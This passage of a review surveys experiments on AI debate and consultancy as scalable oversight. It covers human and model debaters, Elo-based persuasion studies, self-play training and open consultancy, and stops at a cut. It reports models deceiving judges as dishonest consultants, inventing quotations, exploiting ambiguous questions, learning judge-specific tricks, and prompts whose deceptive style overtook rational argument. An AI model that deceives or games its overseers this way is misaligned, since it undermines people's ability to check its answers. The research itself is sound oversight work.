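With GPT-4, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the question about Pashkov, both copies of the model kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. After seven rounds the judge called the debate "circular at this point" and gave the right answer a probability of only 65%. Across all the GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

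GPT-4 was also worse than human consultants at deceiving judges. It fooled them in only 13% of the sessions in which it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for humans. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, at 74%, perhaps because they could never be sure that it wasn't hiding something.

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate will become more useful as debaters improve. But neither change is statistically significant by itself, and skill is not the only difference between GPT-4 and a student debater. GPT-4 had also been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have weakened it specifically as a dishonest consultant. Later experiments with models on the same dataset vary the debaters' strength more systematically.

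### Why 2022 failed and 2023 succeeded

Michael and colleagues attribute the change partly to the judge's access to the text. In 2022 a judge could search the story, and did fairly well without any arguments. In 2023 a judge who ignored the debaters could only guess. This explains why the debaters mattered more, but not why debate beat consultancy, since the judge had no direct access to the story in either. Access may still have affected that comparison indirectly, because a judge who could search the story might have caught some of a consultant's omissions.

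The number of turns is a weaker explanation. Adding rebuttals in 2022 made no difference, and judges in 2023 were less accurate after consultancies than after debates, even though the consultancies were longer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that a model judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between models. Whether debaters expect a reply may matter more. The 2022 writers knew that the exchange would end after one rebuttal, whereas in 2023 another round was always possible, so a false claim was riskier. The judge could also clear up misunderstandings by asking questions, although consultancy allowed that too.

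Debating skill probably contributed, but the 2022 writers were competent professionals with a financial incentive to win. The judges may have differed more between the two studies. Most of the 2023 judges had competitive debating experience, and they received feedback after every session and discussed their mistakes in regular meetings. The Mechanical Turk workers also improved with practice, but only by about four points. It is hard to separate the judges' effect from the others without an experiment that pairs the same debaters with trained and untrained judges.

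The interpretation of these results depends most on the baseline. In 2022 the comparison group already saw quotations chosen by opposing experts, so debate added only the arguments, which did not help. In 2023 the comparison group heard from one side only, so debate added both an opponent's evidence and an opponent's arguments, which together improved results by 10 points. The findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from having someone on each side choose what the judge sees. In the Pashkov debate, for example, much of the benefit came from the quotation about the invoice.

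One could test this by showing blind judges the quotations from both sides of a 2023 debate without the arguments, a condition Michael and colleagues did not include. Debate can look far better still when it is compared with a judge who sees nothing. For example, Khan and colleagues report 88% accuracy for human judges of model debates, against 60% for a naive baseline.

There is some evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy extends beyond fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4 to 10 points better with two opposing AI advisers than with one. But in his later talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael still listed the NYU study's single domain as a caveat to its result.

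Stories also limit this kind of experiment. Bowman pointed out that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the entire story and the judge can just read it. The NYU group next tried a knowledge gap that quotations can't close, asking people who could not program to judge debates between models about what a piece of code would output. According to *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem*, they dropped the project after two small pilots, mainly because the models argued for wrong answers too poorly to test the judges properly.

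## Language models debating stories the judge cannot read

When GPT-4 replaced the students in NYU's 2023 experiment, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues expected this to change as models became better debaters. That is easier to test with models than with people, because an experimenter can make a model more persuasive while keeping the stories, questions and judge the same. Researchers at Anthropic, University College London and NYU did this in 2023 and 2024, using QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. They tested whether being more persuasive helps the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

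### Training Claude 2 to win arguments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the first of these experiments. The debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2, which Anthropic had released that year. In earlier attempts at the company, models had ignored their opponents and become incoherent over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan gave each debater only one turn. Two copies of the model read the story, and each argued for its assigned answer without seeing the other's argument, so it could try to anticipate objections but not reply to them. As at NYU, software checked the quotations, and the judge was told to trust only those labelled as verified.

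The debaters were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was calculated from the judge's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers, z_A and z_B, and did not depend on which answer was correct. The argument for A earns z_A − z_B and the argument for B earns z_B − z_A. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so if the judge gives A a probability of 80%, the argument for A earns log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the argument for B earns about −1.39. Radhakrishnan also added a reward from a separate preference model at first, but later found that it made little difference.

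The judge trained alongside the debaters on 1,586 questions, and its training used the correct answers. Irving and colleagues had warned that training the judge this way makes for a bad test of debate. Anthropic's longer-term plan partly addressed this objection. It was to train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task to see whether the judge still reached the right answers. The 2023 experiment covered only the first stage. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions that the models had not trained on.

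| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge trained on the same questions and answers, but its accuracy on new questions stayed the same. The judge that saw the arguments improved, and its lead over the blind judge grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. It must have got better at using the arguments, because just learning what correct answers tend to look like would have helped the blind judge too.

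But these are averages over debaters of every strength, so they mostly reflect the judge's progress. Later versions of the debaters did beat earlier ones, but when the two debaters were evenly matched, the judge was not clearly more accurate with a strong pair than with a weak one. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not capable enough for the effect to appear. When the debaters differed in strength, the verdict depended heavily on which side had the stronger one, although training made the judge more resistant to this. The experiment also had no consultancy baseline, so it can't show how much an opponent adds.

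### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues published a larger study that varied the debaters' strength without relying on training. The debaters included GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI and Claude 2.1 and 1.3 from Anthropic. Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. The instructions suggested an opening statement, then an attack on the opponent's case, then a rebuttal. Each model could first plan in a hidden scratchpad, which made it noticeably more persuasive.

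The main way of strengthening a debater was best-of-N selection, in which a second model chose among N versions of each argument. Like the judge, this model had not read the story. To compare the versions, Khan and colleagues paired each with the same dummy reply, in which the opponent claimed to be right without giving reasons, and measured the probability that the second model gave to the debater's answer.

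In one example, a debater had to argue that the narrator of a story did not regard a con man called Gorb as a hero. A version with quotes showing the narrator's suspicions and his curt goodbye raised the probability of the debater's answer to 99.98%. Another version reached 95.4%, but it included a quote in which the narrator admired the trick "intellectually", which the opponent could use. Both versions would have beaten the dummy reply, but best-of-N keeps the higher-scoring one, so even a small difference in persuasiveness can decide which argument the judge sees.

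In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of the debater's draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This helped, but best-of-N helped more. For GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-N stopped improving at about 16 versions.

Factors other than the quality of the arguments can sway a model judge. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words and rejected arguments outside the range of 70 to 150. Consultants could write twice as much, which kept the total length of the transcripts about equal. Model judges also favoured answers in a certain position, so each debate was judged twice, with the answers swapped. The judge initially accepted invented quotations as readily as genuine ones, even though software had labelled them, but more explicit instructions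 corrected this.

A subtler problem was that models defending a wrong answer sometimes admitted it was wrong, as the companies had trained them to be helpful and honest. If they always concede, the judge is always right, but this doesn't show how accurate the judge would be against a model that keeps arguing or doesn't know the answer itself. Khan and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same instructions and chose the wording that won most often across both sides, ignoring judge accuracy. A debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses half its debates, so this method selects against instructions that lead to concessions.

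### Measuring whether persuasion favours the truth

To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each debater has a rating E, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher should win 76%. Claude 2.1 without best-of-N was set at a rating of 0. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments had a rating of 141, so it should beat that version of Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates.

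The ratings came from a tournament among 20 debaters, each of which was one of four models using a particular amount of best-of-N and critique. In each of four rounds, every debater met an opponent with a similar record. Each pair debated 291 questions and then swapped sides, so that neither could benefit from having the easier answers to defend.

The overall rating measures how persuasive a debater is but not whether persuasion favours the truth. For that, Khan and colleagues calculated two more ratings for each debater, one for the debates in which it defended the correct answer (E^C) and one for those in which it defended the wrong answer (E^I). The difference, E^C − E^I, is the honest side's advantage. If two copies of the same debater meet, the formula gives an honest win rate, and so a judge accuracy, of

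1 / (1 + 10^(−(E^C − E^I)/400))

Greater skill could raise both ratings equally, in which case the judge would be no more accurate. It could also help the liar more, and then accuracy would fall. The hopeful case looks like this:

| Invented ratings | Defending the correct answer | Defending the wrong answer | Honest advantage | Judge accuracy with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak debater | 20 | −20 | 40 | 56% |
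| Strong debater | 240 | 40 | 200 | 76% |

The strong debater scores 220 points more than the weak one when defending the truth but only 60 more when defending a falsehood, so the judge is more accurate when two strong debaters meet than when two weak ones do. A strong debater defending a falsehood would still beat a weak one defending the truth 53% of the time, with a score of 40 to 20. Radhakrishnan had seen this danger when the two sides differed in strength, and it is why the proposal has a model debate a copy of itself.

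Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating, whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. A developer can calculate the overall rating without knowing any correct answers, and so could try to raise it even on questions that nobody can answer. If accuracy rises with the rating, training models to win debates should make the verdicts more accurate.

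One reason for caution about this trend is that the underlying model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, so the trend partly reflects the difference between models that understand the stories poorly and models that understand them well. The trend is also less clear among the strongest debaters, and a later NYU paper called its direction ambiguous at the level of GPT-4. When Khan and colleagues used a model other than the judge to pick the best of N arguments, the judge was less accurate and its accuracy was less strongly linked to debating skill.

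The stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations, so quoting accurately made a debater both more persuasive and more informative. Persuasion may favour the truth here largely because debaters are more likely to win when they show the judge more of the story.

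### Why stronger consultants made the judge worse

With consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N made the consultant more persuasive. This happened because persuasion helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

The arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. Since half the consultants argue for wrong answers, judge accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. When a is already close to 1, a more persuasive consultant can hardly raise it but can still raise b. Khan and colleagues also suggested, perhaps correctly, that the companies had already trained their models to argue well for correct answers, so best-of-N had more to add when the answer was wrong.

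The judge was also very trusting. It agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so it could not be right on more than 60% of questions. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted at least 80% of the wrong ones. The judge's gullibility therefore explains much of consultancy's low accuracy in this study, and a more sceptical judge would make the comparison with debate fairer.

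### The results with models and people as judges

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants, choosing from 16 arguments each time. The figures are the share of questions the judge answered correctly.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (blind) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

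A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. The blind model judge did no better than guessing, whereas Radhakrishnan's answered about 67% of questions correctly. The choice of questions probably explains some of this difference. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction and kept only the questions that every careful reader answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong.

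The human judges were 21 people hired through an annotation company. They practised on easier questions and learned the correct answers to those, but never to the harder questions used in the experiment. The researchers selected them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the answers. This mimics the situation debate is meant for, where nobody can check the judge's verdicts. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% for blind judges comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison with it is less exact.

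Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions made no difference to judges' accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers, since judges could use questions to settle remaining doubts. The result was fairly stable across seven smaller experiments that the team had run in the preceding weeks with different models, instructions and argument lengths. In all seven, human judges of finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both.

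Quanta Magazine described this study and one from Google DeepMind as the first empirical evidence that a debate between two language models helps a judge recognise the truth.

The mistakes resembled those in the human debates at NYU. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often leaving out a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not properly answer its opponent. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, not the judges, were now the main limit on accuracy.

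When four to eight people had judged the same question, adding up their confidence in each answer also raised debate accuracy, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so combining their verdicts evened out both chance weaknesses in the debaters' arguments and the judges' mistakes.

### Quotations without arguments

The NYU researchers had not tested whether judges need arguments as well as the quotations that the two sides choose. Khan and colleagues ran a version of that test with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The debaters could use only quotations in one condition, only arguments in another, and both in the third.

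The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Anything the debaters wrote in their own words helped the one defending the wrong answer, who has few useful passages to quote but can make an irrelevant passage look like evidence by adding a sentence of commentary. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same in 2022, when quotations alone helped people at least as much as quotations with arguments.

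Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them easier to read and they are closer to real use. They also warned that their results depend on having evidence the judge can trust. Without checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true, and a judge who had not read the real story could not tell. Many disputes have no equivalent of a quotation checker. For instance, an expert's knowledge may come from thousands of sources that no single passage can represent.

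### Learning to debate by self-play

In September 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael returned to training debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate debates from the NYU experiment and from the study by Khan and colleagues. The model then practised by debating against itself.

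The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to predict the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in those two studies. This training was meant to correct the gullibility described above. Before it, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although it should have done so only half the time. Afterwards, its stated probabilities were much closer to how often it was right. About one in ten of the human verdicts in the training data was wrong, and the data included no transcripts from the new debaters. The judge was not trained any further once it began judging their debates.

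The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Standard DPO starts with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Here, the responses are two speeches, y₀ and y₁, for the same side of a debate. The model's own preference for y₀ is

P_θ = σ(β · [log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

Here, π_θ(y) is the probability that the model produces speech y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability before this training. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If y₀ is the better speech, standard DPO pushes P_θ towards 1, making y₀ more likely relative to y₁ than it was before this training.

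A label of "better" or "worse" throws away information, because the judge also gives a level of confidence. Arnesen and colleagues replaced the label with a target that depends on the size of the difference:

target for P_θ = σ(7 · (C₀ − C₁))

C₀ and C₁ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after each speech. If these are 0.70 and 0.65, the target is 0.59, so the model learns only a slight preference for the first speech. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the target is 0.985. Standard DPO would use a target of 1 in both cases, which could train the model on differences that are mostly noise. In a trial, debaters trained with variants that used the judge's confidence clearly beat one trained with standard DPO.

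The judge scores only finished debates, so the researchers branched each debate to get scores for first-round speeches. The debater in training writes two opening speeches, and each begins a separate debate. In the second round it writes two speeches in each of these debates, which makes four finished debates for the judge to score. A second-round speech takes the score of its debate, while an opening speech takes the average score of the two debates that contain it. This gives three pairs of speeches, one from the first round and two from the second. With 1,252 questions and both sides of each, there were 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

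After this training, the debater won 82.5% of its matches against its starting version, which had only learned to imitate earlier debates. When copies of the trained debater debated each other on 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than when copies of the starting version did (p < 10⁻⁶). Radhakrishnan had looked for this effect and not found it. The improvement in accuracy is small compared with the gain in winning, so most of what the debater learned must have helped it equally on either side.

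The consultants also learned to persuade. The judge accepted the starting version's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained version's about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the material repeated quotations from its first.

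Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to see whether the debaters and consultants had only found weaknesses in one judge. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. An opponent would make such tricks less rewarding, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside one with evidence.

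### Both sides matter more than replies

Ordinary, or single, consultancy differs from debate in several ways at once. The judge hears only one side, cannot compare two cases and gets no rebuttals. To separate these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two more baselines that use the same consultant.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge assesses the two separately, and the researchers average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the judge believes almost anything. After hearing the consultant for the right answer, it gives that answer a probability of 0.9. After hearing the consultant for the wrong answer, it gives the right answer only 0.3. Single consultancy would count one success and one failure. The average for the right answer is 0.6, so ensembling gets the question right even though the judge was fooled once.

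In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict, so it can compare them. The consultants never see each other's speeches and so cannot reply to them. The table gives the average accuracy over all stages of training.

| Format | What it adds to the row above | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for the other answer | 72% |
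| Double consultancy | Both cases read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% |

Debate is 9 points better than single consultancy. The judge gains 4 of these points from hearing a case for each answer and another 3 from comparing the cases directly. Everything else that debate adds accounts for the other 2, so more than three-quarters of debate's advantage comes from showing the judge both sides.

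Even those last 2 points may have little to do with the replies. Arnesen and colleagues trained another debater for debates with only one round, where no reply is possible, and the judge was just as accurate. A one-round debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the speakers trained. There was no difference at the start of training, but from the middle onwards the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. Training against an opponent seems to teach a model to argue in a more useful way, even when the judge never sees the two sides respond to each other.

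Khan and colleagues had seen similar signs. Their model judges performed best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse as the debate went on.

This fits poorly with the original argument for debate. Irving and colleagues expected the truth to win because an opponent can point out the flaw in a lie, and none of these experiments shows much of that. But the debaters may just have been bad at debating. In one of the published transcripts, two debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. In the second round, each claims that the other has misinterpreted a character's words and then returns to its own case, which tells a judge little. Better debaters might write more useful replies, and replies might matter more when the story is longer or the question is harder.

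The results by difficulty give this some support. Arnesen and colleagues sorted the questions by having the starting version of the debater choose which answer to defend. It chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions, and they treated those as easy and the rest as hard.

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
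| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate and double consultancy are about equal on easy questions. Debate leads by 3.7 points on hard ones, so nearly all of its remaining advantage comes from the questions where a judge most needs help. The table also shows that a debate can reveal more than the debater's own opinion. The starting model preferred the wrong answer on every hard question, yet the judge chose the right one in almost two-thirds of those debates. A judge who always accepted the model's preferred answer would be right on 66% of all questions, compared with 77% for debate. However, the model had learned to argue rather than to answer questions, so its preferences probably understate what it could work out from the story.

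The judge's ability must have helped too. GPT-4-Turbo is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and could infer more from a quotation than the debaters had. The debaters' only advantage was having read the story. A judge weaker than the debaters in every respect might benefit much less from the same transcripts.

### A small replication and a tournament of prompts

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' code for about $60. GPT-4-Turbo took every role and answered 40 questions in each format, without best-of-N sampling. The judge was right on 82.5% of the questions after a debate and on 40% when answering blind. It accepted the consultant's answer 97.5% of the time when that answer was correct, but rejected it only 32.5% of the time when it was wrong. Fleming reports an overall accuracy of 57.5% with a consultant, although these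 two figures average 65%.

With only 40 questions, the standard error for debate is about 6 points. The replication confirms that debate beats a blind judge by a wide margin and shows that the advantage doesn't depend on best-of-N. It cannot show whether more persuasive debaters would have done better. The judge already accepted 97.5% of honest consultants' answers, so being more persuasive could hardly help them, though it could help the others a lot.

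A year later, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, made debaters stronger by changing only their instructions. They began with 35 short prompts in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority, flattery and deception. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model used these prompts to debate QuALITY stories. The researchers ranked the prompts by Elo rating, dropped the lower-rated half in each style, and had a language model write new ones inspired by those that remained. They repeated this for 20 generations.

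The researchers ran the same process with two different goals. In one, they scored a prompt for winning debates, and in the other, they scored a pair of prompts for leading the judge to the correct answer. The second goal often produced more accurate verdicts on the questions used for selection, but this advantage tended to disappear on new questions. In 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, the prompts selected for winning lost less accuracy when the questions changed than the pairs selected for accuracy. The difference was as large as 13.94 percentage points.

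The experiment supports selecting prompts for persuasiveness mainly when few correct answers are known, which is the situation debate is meant for. Some of the selections used only three questions, and prompts that help a judge on three particular questions may do so largely by luck. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selecting for correct answers worked slightly better.

Reedi and colleagues also found that prompts with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test used ten questions and one of the seven styles consisted of deliberately bad prompts. The researchers kept those prompts bad by removing the best of them in every generation, and including a group that is certain to do badly makes a correlation larger.

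The most troubling result is that deception overtook rational argument in the last two of the 20 generations, after rational argument had led for most of them. Accuracy can still rise, because the debater with the correct answer may use the same deceptive prompt as its opponent and also has the better evidence. But a system trained this way would have learned to deceive as well as to win. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal.

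More persuasive writing does not help in every format either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreements on difficult science questions instead of competing for a verdict. Picking the most persuasive of two or four arguments (best-of-N) brought no meaningful improvement.

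## Language models debating questions the judge can read in full

A judge that can read everything doesn't need quotations from the debaters and could answer the question alone, so a debate is worth holding only if it makes the judge more accurate than it would be alone. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate does this in 2024, on nine sets of questions, using about five million calls to language models.

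### Nine sets of questions and four judges

Each question had two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer, and each set contributed 128 questions.

| Family | Question sets | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ); graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation (GPQA) | The story, article or explanation |
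| Closed questions | Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU); school mathematics (GSM8K); questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA); GPQA without the explanation | Nothing |
| Images | College-level questions about pictures (MMMU) | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each turn the debating model chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Each consultancy ran twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on the image tasks the judge was as capable as the debaters.

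Debate beat consultancy in all three families. The comparison with a judge who answers alone, without the hidden text where there is one, came out differently:

| Family | Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Hidden text | The other three | Better |
| Closed questions | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed questions | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
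| Closed questions | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Closed questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |
| Images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

In the hidden-text family, every judge did best when it could read the text. On closed questions, the two mid-strength judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. Only GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and the evidence for that is weak. Even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests would have a nearly one in five chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

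Kenton and colleagues write that a clear win for debate over the judge answering alone would have been strong evidence for debate, but they did not see one. They suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly and rarely on judging debates. Some training in judging might help.

### What went wrong in the debates

The researchers read 24 debates on closed questions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The judge had all the information it needed for the logic puzzles but could not process it, whereas Khan and colleagues had blamed most failures in the debates about hidden stories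 on the honest debater's choice of quotations.

The other twelve debates used questions from TruthfulQA. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. OpenAI's physics debaters had used ambiguous wording in a similar way.

Changes to the format made little difference. One round worked as well as three. Choosing from four drafts made the debater more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict often made its verdicts worse, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

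Kenton and colleagues also repeated the test of whether persuasion favours the truth, using five debaters of different strengths. All five were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On closed questions, however, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's strength, and the judge's accuracy depended less on who was debating. Stronger debaters improved the judge's verdicts mainly when the text was hidden, probably because the judge then relied on them for information.

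### Was consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate consistently beat consultancy, but this may not mean much, since the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary use of an AI system resembles consultancy, in that one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But in ordinary use, nobody tells the model which answer to defend.

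Fabien Roger proposed a fairer baseline in *Open consultancy* (2024). The consultant picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge gives to that side. After training, users take the consultant's choice as the answer without asking the judge. The consultant may be dishonest, but training still pushes it towards the truth as long as the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood.

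Roger argued that this can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose a judge rates the case for the true answer at 0.55 on average and the case for the false one at 0.50, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the side with the higher rating wins the debate, the true answer wins only about 55% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict this variation does best by always picking the side with the higher average, so it would always be right. For much the same reason, the network that learned from the verdicts of pixel debates in 2019 became more accurate than the verdicts themselves.

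An open consultant can also work through a long calculation in front of the judge and then pick the side that the result supports. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do this, because half the time the result would help its opponent.

Akbir Khan, who had led the study of more persuasive debaters, replied that an argument can be more convincing in one format than in another. He wrote that he could produce plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge in a consultancy might accept whichever argument it heard, but a judge in a debate has to compare them. He added that when the false case is more convincing, an open consultant would learn to defend it every time, while an assigned consultant does so only half the time.

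Another commenter, who had worked on the earlier experiments, defended assigning sides at random, because a judge can score well by agreeing with a consultant that is usually right. The commenter added that a model trained through debate would also choose its own answers, so open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger accepted that random assignment helps diagnose how debate works, but he wanted researchers to use the best available alternative when asking how to get answers from an untrusted expert.

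### Judges who follow a wrong choice

Kenton and colleagues compared the two open formats, open consultancy and open debate, without training any models. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as the side it would choose. From their existing transcripts, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that side. They kept all the debates and labelled the debater on that side the protagonist. The model's answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions.

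In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge sided with the protagonist somewhat less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. The following example shows why this matters for training:

| Invented figures, 100 questions | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts (out of 84) | 76 | 70 |
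| Wrong answers the judge accepts (out of 16) | 14 | 8 |
| Judge accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 16% | 10% |

The judge is equally accurate in debate and consultancy, but it rewards different answers. The model starts out wrong on 16% of the questions, and in consultancy 16% of the rewarded answers are also wrong, so the judge filters out almost none of the mistakes. In debate, the judge filters out half of them but also rejects a few more right answers than in consultancy.

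Open debate did not make the judge more accurate overall. On hidden-text questions, the judge was less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy. In the other two families, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Comments from a reader prompted Kenton and colleagues to look for bugs, and on 11 July 2024 they replaced two of the graphs. The new graphs mainly showed higher judge accuracy with open consultancy, which the first published version had understated.

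Judges also did worse when the consultant had chosen its wrong answer than when it had been assigned one. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Random assignment therefore makes the consultant wrong more often than it would be in practice, but also makes its wrong answers easier to spot.

### A critic that is free to agree

In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the second debater has to oppose the first even when the first is right. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in 2026. In their format, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy with the same solution and no critic.

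The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A correct program has to pass hidden tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1. This measure treats accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones as separate tasks, gives each an F1 score, and averages the two:

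F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For correct solutions, a hit is one the judge accepts, a miss is one it rejects, and a false alarm is a wrong solution it accepts. For wrong solutions, a hit is one the judge rejects, a miss is one it accepts, and a false alarm is a correct solution it rejects. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.378.

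*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists the judge's scores for each pairing of a strong model with a weaker judge. The table shows them multiplied by 100. The critic's scores are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

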